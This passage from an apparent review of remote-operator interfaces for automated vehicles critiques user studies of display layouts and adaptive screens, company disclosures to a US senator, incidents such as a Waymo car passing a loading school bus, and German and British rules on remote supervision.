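However, all participants used the fixed screen first. By the second run, they knew that a request would come, that they had to click on the road, and which way the road went. Most people would be faster the second time even with the same screen, and they might also find the system easier to use. If half had started with the adaptive screen, practice would have helped both screens equally, so any remaining difference would have come from the screens. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still conclude that the display should adapt.

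Practice probably explains much of the gain in speed. Wolf and colleagues describe the measured time as the time people took to guide the vehicle by clicking, and the two screens were identical during that phase. A simpler screen beforehand may have helped people orient themselves, but it did not make the clicking easier.

A third of the participants (12 of 36) also said they saw no difference between the screens. Wolf and colleagues do not report these people's scores separately. If the twelve also rated the second screen as more usable, the missing elements are very unlikely to explain the higher rating. Of the others, 11 preferred the adaptive screen, 4 preferred the fixed one and 9 liked both. If the 15 people with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time.

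The study suggests that people can do without nine elements while the vehicle drives itself, at least when nothing goes wrong. Four participants still thought there was too much information for the task.

### More information before taking over

Graf took the opposite approach, designing a takeover display for remote driving that gives the operator a great deal of information beforehand. A wide main screen shows the camera views with marked objects, the speed, the latency in each direction, the state of the other sensors and the traffic rules. A touchscreen lying flat in front of the operator shows a laser scanner picture and a map, with the destination and the expected paths of other road users. The operator can also call up details of the request there and press a button to take over.

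Graf tested the display with 18 people who had never controlled an automated vehicle remotely. They watched recorded street scenes in which an obstacle or a road closure had triggered the vehicle's request for help, and pressed a button once they felt they understood the situation. They then answered factual questions about the scene.

| Measure | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
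| Correct answers | 31 percent | 51 percent |
| Time before taking over | 17.0 s | 35.1 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 53.6 | 51.9 |

People knew more with the display but took twice as long, and their workload did not differ significantly. The extra time may have improved their answers, since people learn more about a street in 35 seconds than in 17. An experimenter would have to fix the viewing time to separate the display's effect from that of the extra time, as Graf later did when testing the warning symbol for perception failures. The statistical tests also seem to treat each person's repeated tasks as if different people had done them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

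The low scores matter as much as the difference between them. Nobody hurried the participants, yet they chose to take over when they could answer only a third to a half of the questions. How ready they felt was a poor measure of how much they knew. A display could help by showing what the operator has not yet checked, such as the camera view of the side the car is about to move toward.

Wolf and colleagues' adaptive screen marks obstacles and signs only once the operator begins to guide the vehicle, whereas Graf's display marks objects before the takeover. Graf's display is meant for remote drivers, who have to act soon after taking over, while Wolf and colleagues' screen is meant for assistants, who can keep studying the scene before drawing a path. But if an assistant's screen doesn't outline a person until the assistant has accepted control, it should then allow time to look at that person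 before the assistant sends any instruction.

### A shuttle workplace with seven screens

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have developed and tested a remote assistance workplace for automated shuttle buses. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021) describe the first version in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*. Three screens in the top row show the camera images. Below them, one screen shows the state of a single shuttle, another lists requests for help, and a third shows a map of the fleet. The operator draws paths on a touchscreen built into the desk.

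The researchers recruited 13 employees of public transport control centres, all men with at least four years of experience, and analysed the answers of 12. The participants solved three problems:

- A steering fault left the shuttle able to make only gentle turns, so they had to guide it to a car park, inform the passengers and call an engineer.
- A sensor reported an obstacle, and they had to confirm from the camera images that nothing was in the way.
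- A suitcase blocked the door, and they had to ask the passengers to move it.

The professionals rated usability and acceptance above the middle of the scales, workload below it, and their own awareness at about the middle. The researchers suggest that the awareness rating could be due to either the design or the crude prototype, which used still images instead of video.

They also conclude that the screen arrangement directed attention to where it was needed. The study gives only weak support for this because it took place over a video call during the pandemic, so participants clicked through the prototype on an ordinary computer and never had to turn their heads from one screen to another.

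The participants' requests for changes are more useful than their ratings. Several wanted the system to put urgent requests first and highlight them. They also asked for the number of passengers on board and the shuttle's exact position, down to the nearest house number. Control centre staff already know their city, so Kettwich and colleagues suggest using street names, junctions and landmarks to help them connect the camera picture to what they know.

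The researchers also decided that the screen for a single shuttle showed too much. They propose summarising the state of the whole fleet and using colour only for faults. In the prototype, every working system has a green tick, so a red cross stands out less in the column of coloured symbols.

### The same workplace under a second task

Schrank and colleagues then built the workplace with seven real screens and simulated video. They recruited engineers because German law requires an engineering qualification for the job, and they analysed data from 34 of them. The participants had to decide whether a shuttle could drive through a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, set waypoints around a parked vehicle, and choose another route when a road was closed.

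To simulate the other demands on an operator, the researchers added a memory task. A voice read out a digit every five seconds, and participants said whether it matched the previous digit (easier version) or the one two places back (harder version). The table shows averages over the three scenes, calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | No memory task | Easier version | Harder version |
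|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to resolve it | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Self-rated awareness (-5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The memory task did not significantly affect how quickly people accepted a request. They took about seven seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version of the task than with the easier one, but neither time differed significantly from the time without a memory task. Practice probably reduced the measured effect here too, because everyone first solved the scenes without the memory task.

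The fall in self-rated awareness may not mean that participants knew less about the street. Participants rated how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. The score is understanding minus demand plus available attention. A second task adds to the demand and uses up attention, so it can lower the score even if understanding stays the same. Schrank and colleagues do not report the three ratings separately.

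The study also did not measure whether the participants gave the right advice. Each request came with a suggested action, such as giving clearance, and the participants had practised all three scenes beforehand. Someone who approved the suggestion in the puddle scene without looking at the video would have recorded a very short time. A test of this workplace should include some scenes in which the suggestion is wrong, such as a puddle with a broken kerb sticking out of it.

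The workplace scored 76.25 on the System Usability Scale (SUS), which counts as good. Schrank and colleagues infer from the favourable ratings that participants liked having only the information they needed, and argue that designers should leave out everything the task does not require. This may be good advice, but no participant saw a fuller version, so the ratings are not evidence that leaving things out helped. The researchers also suggest marking relevant road users in the video to support awareness. The marks would add to the screen, but they would fit the same principle if operators no longer had to search for those road users.

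### Commands on a tablet

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir tested a remote assistance interface with video screens and a tablet. The operator instructs the vehicle with commands such as "Bypass from Left". The tablet shows the vehicle from behind and slightly above, as in many driving games. A bar along the top shows traffic signs, battery charge and who has control, and a menu offers commands suited to the current problem. A second page shows details that operators need less often, such as the weather and the vehicle's number.

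The click-through prototype had 175 screens. Fourteen people tried it over video calls lasting about 90 minutes. They commented aloud as they dealt with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle on the road. Twelve had operated unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and two had developed such systems.

The prototype scored 2.775 on a usability questionnaire where 1 is best and 7 is worst, close to the average of 2.82 from 21 other studies. It did better than average on usefulness (2.357 against 2.80) but worse on information quality (3.464 against 3.02). With only 14 participants, chance could explain the poorer information score, and the researchers had dropped two questions that did not suit a prototype. Still, the participants' comments also suggest that information quality was a weakness.

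Eleven of the 14 participants did not understand a transparent red rectangle in front of the vehicle, meant to show that it had stopped. Some wanted a red border around the picture, others a red cross or a different colour. Eleven also mistook the microphone symbol for a mute button, and one person thought that control was passing to the passenger. Training would prevent some of these mistakes. But showing "who has control", which experts rated as necessary, helps only if the operator reads the display correctly, and this test shows how easily people can misread it.

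Traffic signs were better received. The bar repeated signs that the car had passed before the operator connected, so it could still show the temporary limit of 30 at the roadworks. One participant called this very useful because operators arrive "from nowhere". Another did not recognise some of the signs, so the symbols have to match the country where the vehicle drives.

Three participants said the video attracted so much attention that operators might miss warnings at the edge of the screen. The researchers suggest keeping elements at the edges to a minimum and putting important ones on the video. Wolf and colleagues instead moved elements to the edges to keep the road visible. A warning about the connection could reasonably cover part of the road briefly, while the battery level could stay at the edge.

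The participants also asked for more features. Six wanted a rear camera or an all-round view, five wanted to explore the map, and four wanted to see speed and similar data. Two asked for recordings of what had happened before the request, and two for a tool to measure gaps and obstacles. A measuring tool would help an operator decide whether a car fits between the cones and the kerb, but only if the depth data are accurate. Some suggestions may reflect participants' earlier jobs. One participant with drone experience wanted a camera that circles above a point, which a car cannot provide.

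The participants liked the view from behind, but one doubted that real sensors could produce it, because other objects block the laser beams. The same person had built something similar for a company and reported that "the users stopped using the cameras and used only this view". If this is common, showing a constructed picture beside the video may not protect operators from recognition errors, because an operator who watches only the constructed picture will not see a worker the software has missed.

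General ratings do not help much in choosing between such interfaces. On the same acceptance scale, from -2 to 2, the tablet scored 0.89 for usefulness and 1.05 for satisfaction, and the seven-screen shuttle workplace scored 0.98 and 1.06. The shuttle workplace, which fills a desk, also had almost the same SUS score as Wolf and colleagues' adaptive screen, which fits on a laptop.

### An alert that held people back

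In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) changed only one element of the interface. Their 24 participants monitored automated vehicles but could not drive or advise them. A 50-inch screen showed videos from 3, 5, 7 or 9 vehicles, and participants had to spot any stuck vehicles and assign them to another operator. Each video had a coloured border, a text message giving the reason for a stop, and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped.

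The border started green and turned amber after a vehicle had been stopped for ten seconds. Red meant that the vehicle could not determine whether it could continue. In each 15-minute trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one long stop, expecting people to overlook more vehicles that needed help.

Participants instead intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help (p = .004) and when it did not (p = .002). The alert therefore made people more patient with both stuck and waiting vehicles, but no better at telling them apart. Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the amber border reassured them that the vehicle had registered the stop.

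The alert's frequency may have strengthened this effect. About two thirds of all stops were long enough to trigger amber, and most stops were harmless, such as waits at red traffic lights. Participants could therefore learn that amber usually meant an ordinary delay and start to ignore it.

Another explanation is that the missing alert looked like a fault. The researchers had told participants that green meant a moving vehicle, so a border that stayed green for most of a minute contradicted both the video and the timer. People may reasonably have intervened because the system seemed to have lost track of the vehicle. The altered stop was also always that vehicle's last in the trial, and its position could have influenced whether people intervened. Testing a version with no coloured borders would help to separate these explanations.

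The vehicle's messages and the timer probably affected decisions more than the border did. When the message asked for help, participants provided it 92 percent of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94 percent of the time. Participants also intervened more when stops were longer (r = .83), and many said they used the timer. But Bogg and Birrell did not test the interface without the messages or the timer, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the alert.

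More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the participants could not see whether anyone was still boarding. Several suggested a camera inside the vehicle or more messages. The message "Stopped for passengers" gives the reason for a stop, but after 40 seconds an operator wants to know whether it still applies. A message such as "second passenger boarding" would show this, as would the time of the last update.

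Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the vehicle is working normally and no message when it is unsure, so that silence prompts the operator to act. This would be risky on a real data link, because the operator could not tell a lost message from an unsure vehicle. If the vehicle sent an explicit "unsure" message instead, the operator could treat silence as a connection problem.

### Showing everything, adapting or letting operators choose

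When an interface shows every element all the time, operators do not have to wonder whether an element is absent or only hidden. Each element also stays in one place, so operators can learn to find it without searching. However, the display can become cluttered, which participants in several of these tests complained about, and operators may miss a warning among thirty other items.

An adaptive screen reduces clutter, but its designer has to decide in advance what the operator needs in each phase. Wolf and colleagues hid nine elements during self-driving, including latency. An operator watching a vehicle drive itself may not need the latency figure unless the picture freezes on an empty road, where the freeze may be hard to notice. A separate warning could cover this case. The designer has to find such exceptions for every hidden element, and testing a scene in which nothing goes wrong will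 not reveal them.

Adapting the commands carries a similar risk. Tener and Lanir assumed that the software would usually identify why the vehicle had stopped, so the menu could show suitable commands. If the software mistakes roadworks for a traffic jam, the menu will show the wrong ones. The researchers therefore added a tab with all commands and a search function. Finding a command there takes longer, and operators will need to do it most often when the software has misidentified the scene and they are already busy working out what is wrong.

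A layout that changes can also misdirect the operator's attention. Kettwich and colleagues arranged their screens with the help of Christopher Wickens's model, in which where people look depends on how conspicuous something is, how much effort it takes to look there, how much they expect to find there, and how valuable the information is. If the speed readout moves from the left to the right, the operator first looks at the empty space where it used to be. Elements that suddenly appear are also conspicuous, so they attract the operator's eye just when it should be on the road. Nick and colleagues' warning that layout changes take mental effort fits this model, but none of these tests measured how long people took to find an element after the screen had changed.

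Elements that appear and disappear should disrupt operators less if each has a fixed place. An operator who knows that latency always appears in the top right corner can look there as soon as it returns. Rearranging the whole screen for each phase would use the space better, but operators would have to learn several layouts instead of one.

Only three of Wolf and colleagues' 36 laypeople and one of the 12 control centre professionals asked to be able to arrange the screen themselves. None of these studies tested the option. It would suit operators with different jobs, since those who assist robotaxis need the cabin camera, unlike those who assist trucks. It might also suit people who have learned to work with another system.

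People are not always good judges of what they need. Wolf and colleagues' laypeople would presumably have removed latency and network quality, and the participants in Mutzenich's experiment do not seem to have noticed that the rear view distracted them. An operator who adjusts the screen on a quiet day may remove an element needed on a bad day. Operators who share a workstation would also have to load their own layouts at the start of a shift, and someone called over to help might not find the stop button's status or the name of whoever has control.

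The shuttle workplace suggests a compromise between fixed and changeable displays. Its central screen always shows the front view, while the screens on either side change when the operator selects another camera or the system switches to one that shows the problem. The operator always knows where to find the front view and can see a problem such as a blocked door without searching through a menu. Designers could also fix the positions of speed, control and connection information and let operators arrange the rest.

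To test this compromise, researchers could give one group a fully fixed screen, another a screen that adapts around a fixed core, and a third the same core with elements they can arrange themselves. All three groups should train until they know their layout, because how people perform on first use mostly reflects surprise. The test should then include a picture that freezes while the vehicle drives itself, a wrong suggestion, and a request that arrives during another request. Researchers should record what people miss and how long they take.

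## Deployed services, incidents and legal requirements

Companies with remote operators on public roads have already had to decide what their displays show. Their choices are useful evidence because staff use these displays for whole shifts and their mistakes have consequences that a click-through prototype cannot reproduce. The choices do not prove that an element helps, since a company may keep one out of habit or because a regulator expects it.

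### What Vay's drivers see

The most detailed public description of a working display concerns Vay's car-sharing service in Las Vegas. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes a workstation with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens. Hans works in Vay's safety department.

Besides the video, drivers see the speed, gear, latency, driving mode, remaining range and warning lights, such as the one for an engine fault. Blue lines show the car's planned path. A "safety corridor" adds a metre on each side, which helps drivers leave room for the doors of parked cars. Other indicators show how hard the car is accelerating, braking or cornering. Microphones outside the car send traffic noise to the driver's headphones, and a headset lets the driver talk to people in the car.

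Several of these elements match what working drivers have asked for elsewhere, especially the car's edges and a substitute for the forces they cannot feel. Hans and Adamy mention neither a map nor highlighted objects. Wolf and colleagues' driving experts considered a map fairly unimportant during operation, which fits its absence here, but they rated marked obstacles at 1.60 out of 2. Highlighting objects would require software that detects them reliably, in addition to the extra cameras that Vay retrofits to ordinary Kia electric cars.

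Hans and Adamy explain that the car must switch to a fallback when it can no longer meet its operating requirements, for example because latency has passed a set limit, which they do not specify. The latency figure on the screen is therefore mainly useful below that limit, when the remote driver can still choose to slow down.

Vay also avoids many situations in which operators would need more from the display. During the study, its cars drove only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour (56 kilometres per hour) and a good enough network connection. A display that works in these conditions may not be enough at night, when the camera picture contains less detail.

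### What robotaxi and truck companies have disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. He asked 14 questions, none of them about what is on the operator's screen, so the replies mention displays only in passing. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that the truck company's specialists can only give information or advice, but does not describe what they see. Four other companies give slightly more detail about what their operators see.

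| Company | What remote staff can see or hear | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Live exterior video, a 3D picture of what the car perceives, earlier footage | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| Zoox | What the automation sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| Motional | Exterior cameras and sensors, but no cabin cameras or sound | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path |
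| Tesla | Video, vehicle data and two-way audio with passengers | Give advice, change the path, move the car slightly, or drive it at up to 10 mph |

Zoox's display of what the car plans to do could reveal a mistake before it happens. At the roadworks, for example, an operator might see that the car plans to follow the lane the cones have closed. Motional's vehicles send their own plan with the request. This saves time but, like the suggested actions in the shuttle workplace, makes it easy for staff to approve the plan without checking it.

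Motional withholds all cabin information from its remote staff, whereas the driving experts unanimously rated cabin sound as necessary. The company may want to protect passengers' privacy. Its staff also do not drive the vehicles, and they have little need to hear the cabin if colleagues handle passenger calls.

The information staff need can change as the automation improves. Motional states in its letter that about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. A display designed for planning paths around parked lorries would suit far fewer of today's requests. Many studies use a blocked lane as their main scenario, so they may describe a task that is disappearing at some companies.

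Tesla's operators provide both remote assistance and remote driving. According to Tesla's letter, they may take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles per hour. Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. Tesla does not say whether operators see the result of the connection check. An operator allowed to drive can infer that the connection was good enough when they started, but it could deteriorate afterwards.

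Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. In its February letter, Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Connection figures and what remains undisclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives the following figures for one-way latency. A dash means that the report contains no figure.

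| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Motional, vehicle to staff | 300 ms | – |
| Motional, staff to vehicle | 80 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

A single "one-way latency" can mislead because latency can differ by direction. Motional's 300 milliseconds affects how old the operator's picture is, and its 80 milliseconds affects how soon the vehicle receives the operator's answer. The other companies may have measured either direction or averaged the two, so their figures are not fully comparable.

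The senator's office considers the longer delays dangerous and cites research that found problems at 300 milliseconds. That research was about remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous in remote assistance. The companies reply that the vehicle keeps driving itself and checks any advice before acting on it. This protects well against hitting a cyclist the vehicle can detect, but not against every kind of bad advice.

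According to Waymo's letter, staff have instructions to escalate a request when latency is significant. They can only do this if they can tell when it is, whether from a figure, a warning or a visibly lagging picture. Waymo does not say which of these it provides.

All seven companies declined to say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its escalation procedures, its ratio of operators to vehicles and the limits on what operators may do, saying competitors could use this information. None of the companies reported a comparison of different displays in their letters.

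Some companies keep records that would be useful for such a comparison. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts, and Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance software. Researchers could use these recordings to check which camera an assistant had open before giving a wrong answer, although a screen recording alone would not show where the assistant was looking.

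### Why remote drivers brake late

Hans and Adamy combined three kinds of evidence to find out what Vay's remote drivers struggle with. They began with the 183 interventions by safety drivers described earlier, which took place over 14,292 kilometres between August 2023 and December 2024. These include only cases where the remote driver was responsible, not technical failures or other road users' mistakes. They then searched vehicle data from 20 drivers for harsh manoeuvres, such as braking at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. Finally, 19 drivers completed a questionnaire.

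Safety drivers intervened about once every 78 kilometres, mostly to prevent minor problems. Of the 183 interventions, 104 were in a class that includes failing to stop at a stop sign or making others react without an emergency manoeuvre. Only two were in the classes where damage to the car was likely.

Trainees with less than 200 kilometres of experience needed significantly more interventions than the others, especially for braking late at signs and reacting too late to other road users. Drivers with 200 to 500 kilometres and those with 500 to 800 did not differ significantly.

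The second part of the study covered 2,644 kilometres and recorded 558 harsh braking events, about one every five kilometres. Drivers who braked late for a stop sign or red light had been travelling faster than 12 miles per hour in 89 percent of cases, and 94 percent of these events ended in a sudden stop. In other events, drivers braked harder than the situation required. Hans and Adamy conclude that stopping at a precise point from higher speeds is one of the main challenges of remote driving.

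The speeds alone do not prove this, because most stops on streets with limits of up to 35 miles per hour begin at more than 12 miles per hour. The study also has no comparison group of people driving the same streets from inside the car, who would sometimes brake hard too. The published counts for the four kinds of harsh event add up to 1,679, but the stated total is 1,646.

The questionnaire gives better evidence that braking is difficult. Eleven of the 19 drivers described it as challenging, particularly because they lacked physical feedback and found distance and speed hard to judge. One said it could be difficult to find the right brake pressure without stopping too harshly.

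Some drivers use the display to solve this problem. One driver with 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres of experience lines up the box showing the stopping distance with the stop line, and combines this with "intuitive braking". Hans and Adamy also call the display of acceleration forces a helpful substitute for what drivers would feel in the car. A driver with more than 3,000 kilometres of experience reported that braking had become second nature.

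These are rare examples of working drivers explaining how they use a particular display element, but the examples do not show how much the element helps. The trainees presumably had the same stopping aid and still braked late, perhaps because they had not yet learned to use it or were watching the traffic instead. Vay could test the aid by giving it to only half the trainees for their first 200 kilometres and counting late stops in both groups.

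The study provides much less evidence about latency and network indicators. Hans and Adamy excluded technical failures, including the cases in which a connection problem was most clearly the cause. Latency may also have contributed to many of the late stops, but the published results do not relate individual interventions to the latency at the time.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the clearest record of an error in remote assistance. This preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) covers an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

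Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so traffic in both directions had to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

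The NTSB does not report what the agent could see, so the cause of the wrong answer is unclear. One possible cause is the question, which asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" does not show which part the agent meant. Asking the two questions separately would remove this ambiguity. Adding a "cannot tell" option would mean an unsure agent did not have to guess, and stating that the car will pass the bus after a "No" would make the consequence clear.

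The agent may also have answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents' performance by both correctness and handling time, and requests usually take only seconds. If the agent saw the four cars drive past the bus, the wrong answer could have seemed more plausible, since drivers normally wait when a bus is loading children. The NTSB account does not confirm that the agent saw those cars or felt under pressure.

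Poor image quality is another possible explanation, even though the weather was clear. The car was facing roughly east about half an hour after sunrise, so glare may have made the lights hard to see. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, and a camera can miss very short flashes. The stop arms would have been a more dependable cue because they stayed extended.

An enlarged view of the stop arms next to the question might have helped with either problem. Highlighting the whole bus would probably have added little, because a bus is hard to miss. A stop-arm symbol could have made matters worse, because the software needed help with this very point and might not have shown the symbol. Waymo's tool for rewinding the video could have shown the lights flashing and the arms extending, but only if the agent used it.

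The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent received outdated information over a slow connection. Waymo's median delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds, which could hardly explain the error, since the bus would have looked almost the same 150 milliseconds earlier. The error could be explained if the picture had frozen before the bus's signals came on, and a clear display of the picture's age would then have revealed the problem. The office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence. The agent's location makes it less likely that they lacked one, but knowing the rules for school buses also depends on training.

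The incident also shows a gap in the companies' assurance that vehicles reject unsafe advice. Waymo writes that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions based on current conditions. But the lane beside the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found none. The bus's signals legally required the car to wait, and the agent had just told the car that there were no signals.

Remote staff are only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. The company had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now reviewing whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated all affected vehicles. The incident counts cover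 violations by the cars, so they do not show how often remote staff gave a wrong answer.

### Collisions and manoeuvres at low speed

Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive the car, so they can cause a collision more directly. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, summarises Tesla's report to NHTSA about a collision in Houston. A Model Y had stopped at a dead end in a residential area. A remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Tesla had filed reports on remote interventions in July 2025 and January 2026, but this was the first to list a remote operator as the driver.

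Delay is unlikely to be the main cause. At 2 miles per hour, the car moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, and an operator who had noticed the stump would probably have left more room than that. Grass or a blind spot close to the car may have hidden a low stump. Walford does not report what the operator could see.

A view of the ground around the car, combined from several cameras, might have revealed the stump. Lines showing the car's predicted path would have helped only if the operator had already noticed the stump. Highlighting obstacles on the display could have drawn attention to it, if the software could recognise a stump in grass. Remote drivers cannot feel the ground tilt, so a slope indicator could also have warned the operator that the car was leaving the road.

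Lack of practice is an equally plausible explanation. Tesla reserves direct control for rare cases, so its operators have few opportunities to learn how the car behaves. Vay's trainees had to drive hundreds of kilometres before safety drivers intervened less often. A dead end also leaves little space to correct a mistake.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a similar manoeuvre by a Zoox robotaxi that ended without a reported error. On 20 June 2026, the empty car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. It then reversed under a remote operator's guidance, and firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes.

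Zoox recalled the software because it might fail to detect heavy smoke, and the report contains no criticism of the operator. But the operator had to judge whether anyone was behind the car at a busy emergency scene. A rear view would have been essential for this, although it lowered awareness of the road ahead in Mutzenich's experiment. Highlighting would have been less dependable, because smoke can impair the sensors as well as the operator's view.

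### Binding rules

German law sets some of the clearest requirements for the information a remote assistant receives. The Road Traffic Act calls this person a "technical supervisor". Under section 1e, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely, propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and supply the data needed to assess the situation. It must also report faults without delay and present requests and status signals in a visible, audible or otherwise perceptible form.

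Under Section 1f, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data let them assess the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. At the roadworks, a supervisor who cannot see whether a worker is standing behind the excavator therefore has a legal reason to refuse. A display with only "yes" and "no" buttons would be poorly suited to this duty.

The Act does not prescribe particular display elements, so a designer could supply the necessary data through video, marked objects, a map or a combination of them. The Act requires a sufficiently stable radio connection but sets no latency limit, and it does not require the supervisor's screen to show latency. If the connection fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

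German law long had no corresponding rules for remote driving. Baumann, Bengler and colleagues note in *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* that in November 2023 remote driving was possible only in individually authorised test drives. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed it in approved areas, initially for five years.

In the United States, the senator's office found no federal standard for the latency of remote assistance, but Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Zoox's letter also refers to a California rule on training remote operators. Nuro reports that the state reviews the company's California-based assistants and adds them to Nuro's permits. These requirements concern who the operators are and how companies train them more than what their screens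 show.

NHTSA can also demand information after an incident. In an inquiry about Waymo cars in school zones, it asked when each car had requested remote assistance, where the assistant was and what the latency was. The answers are blank in the public version of Waymo's reply. NHTSA also asked for the cars' video and for reconstructions of their planned paths, but not specifically for a recording of the assistant's screen. Without one, investigators may not know which view the assistant had open, even if they know exactly what the car's cameras captured.

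### Guidance and industry standards

The British government's Code of Practice for trials allowed a remote operator to replace the safety driver, but the organisation running the trial had to show that the remote operator could have the same level of oversight as someone in the vehicle (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021, *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*).

Kalaiyarasan and colleagues point out that the code did not make clear how to demonstrate "the same level of oversight". The phrase could mean an equally wide view, an equally quick response or an equally low risk of collision, and each would need a different test. A display might also meet the standard in clear weather but fail it in rain, which wets the camera lens while wipers keep the windscreen clear. The code called for a safety case, a documented argument that the risk was tolerable, but let the organisation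 choose the evidence.

In the United States, companies often refer to a voluntary document published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. According to Interiano, it defines remote assistance and includes guidance on training and on responding to a vehicle's request. Waymo hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme against the document. The auditors spent several days at an assistance centre and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the guidance.

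A company can follow this guidance and still have a display that doesn't work. An auditor can confirm that agents were trained and that the vehicle kept control, yet an agent can still misread a stop arm. Aurora also says that it led the consortium's effort to define remote assistance, and it now reports that it conforms to the result. Companies know the work well enough to write useful guidance, but they have little reason to include requirements that their own systems would fail.

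### How expert groups reach their recommendations

The research-needs report relies on the professional judgement of a German working group, which met during 2022 and 2023 at the invitation of the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). Its members came mainly from universities and research institutes, with others from BASt, insurers, a public transport company and the national motorway operator. The list of contributors includes no vehicle manufacturer and no company that sells remote driving.

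The group first defined three uses: remote assistance, continuous remote driving, and remote driving only when the vehicle needs it. It then divided the subject into five areas, including one for the workstation and ergonomics and one for communication technology. For each area, it wrote research questions, assigned them to the uses and sorted them into short, medium and long term.

Baumann and colleagues based this order on how soon the systems in question could be built, not on the importance of each question. A question about a workstation may come before one about a future vehicle only because the workstation already exists. Wolf and colleagues' experts rated how necessary each element was, regardless of when anyone could build it.

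Experts who discuss a display together can correct each other, which they cannot do when each fills in a rating form alone. For example, a communications engineer can tell a psychologist that a proposed warning would arrive too late, and the psychologist can explain why drivers would ignore it even if it came in time. A group can also consider how the elements on a screen affect one another.

But readers usually can't see disagreement in a jointly written report. In Wolf and colleagues' results, they can see that marked road users had a much lower average rating than latency. A working group might settle the same disagreement with a cautious sentence everyone can accept, without revealing how many members had doubts. Senior members may also influence the others.

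The group's conclusions are not independent of the experiments either. Its members included Andreas Schrank and Michael Oehl, who developed and tested the shuttle workplace, and Frank Diermeyer, who worked on the experiment with delay and poor video. They know the evidence unusually well, but any agreement between the report and their studies is not confirmation from two separate sources.

Kalaiyarasan and colleagues used a more traceable method for their British report. They searched the literature with fixed combinations of keywords, interviewed people in the industry and grouped the answers by theme. They also published draft definitions with a survey and revised them in further consultations. Other researchers could repeat the search and check whether it missed important work, which they cannot do with a private discussion.

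The researchers derived the remote operator's responsibilities from those of the safety driver and test assistant inside the vehicle. This is a sensible way to avoid leaving out an existing safety task. It is less suited to finding needs that arise only in remote operation, such as knowing how old the camera image is, so they also had to look at the literature on remote control.
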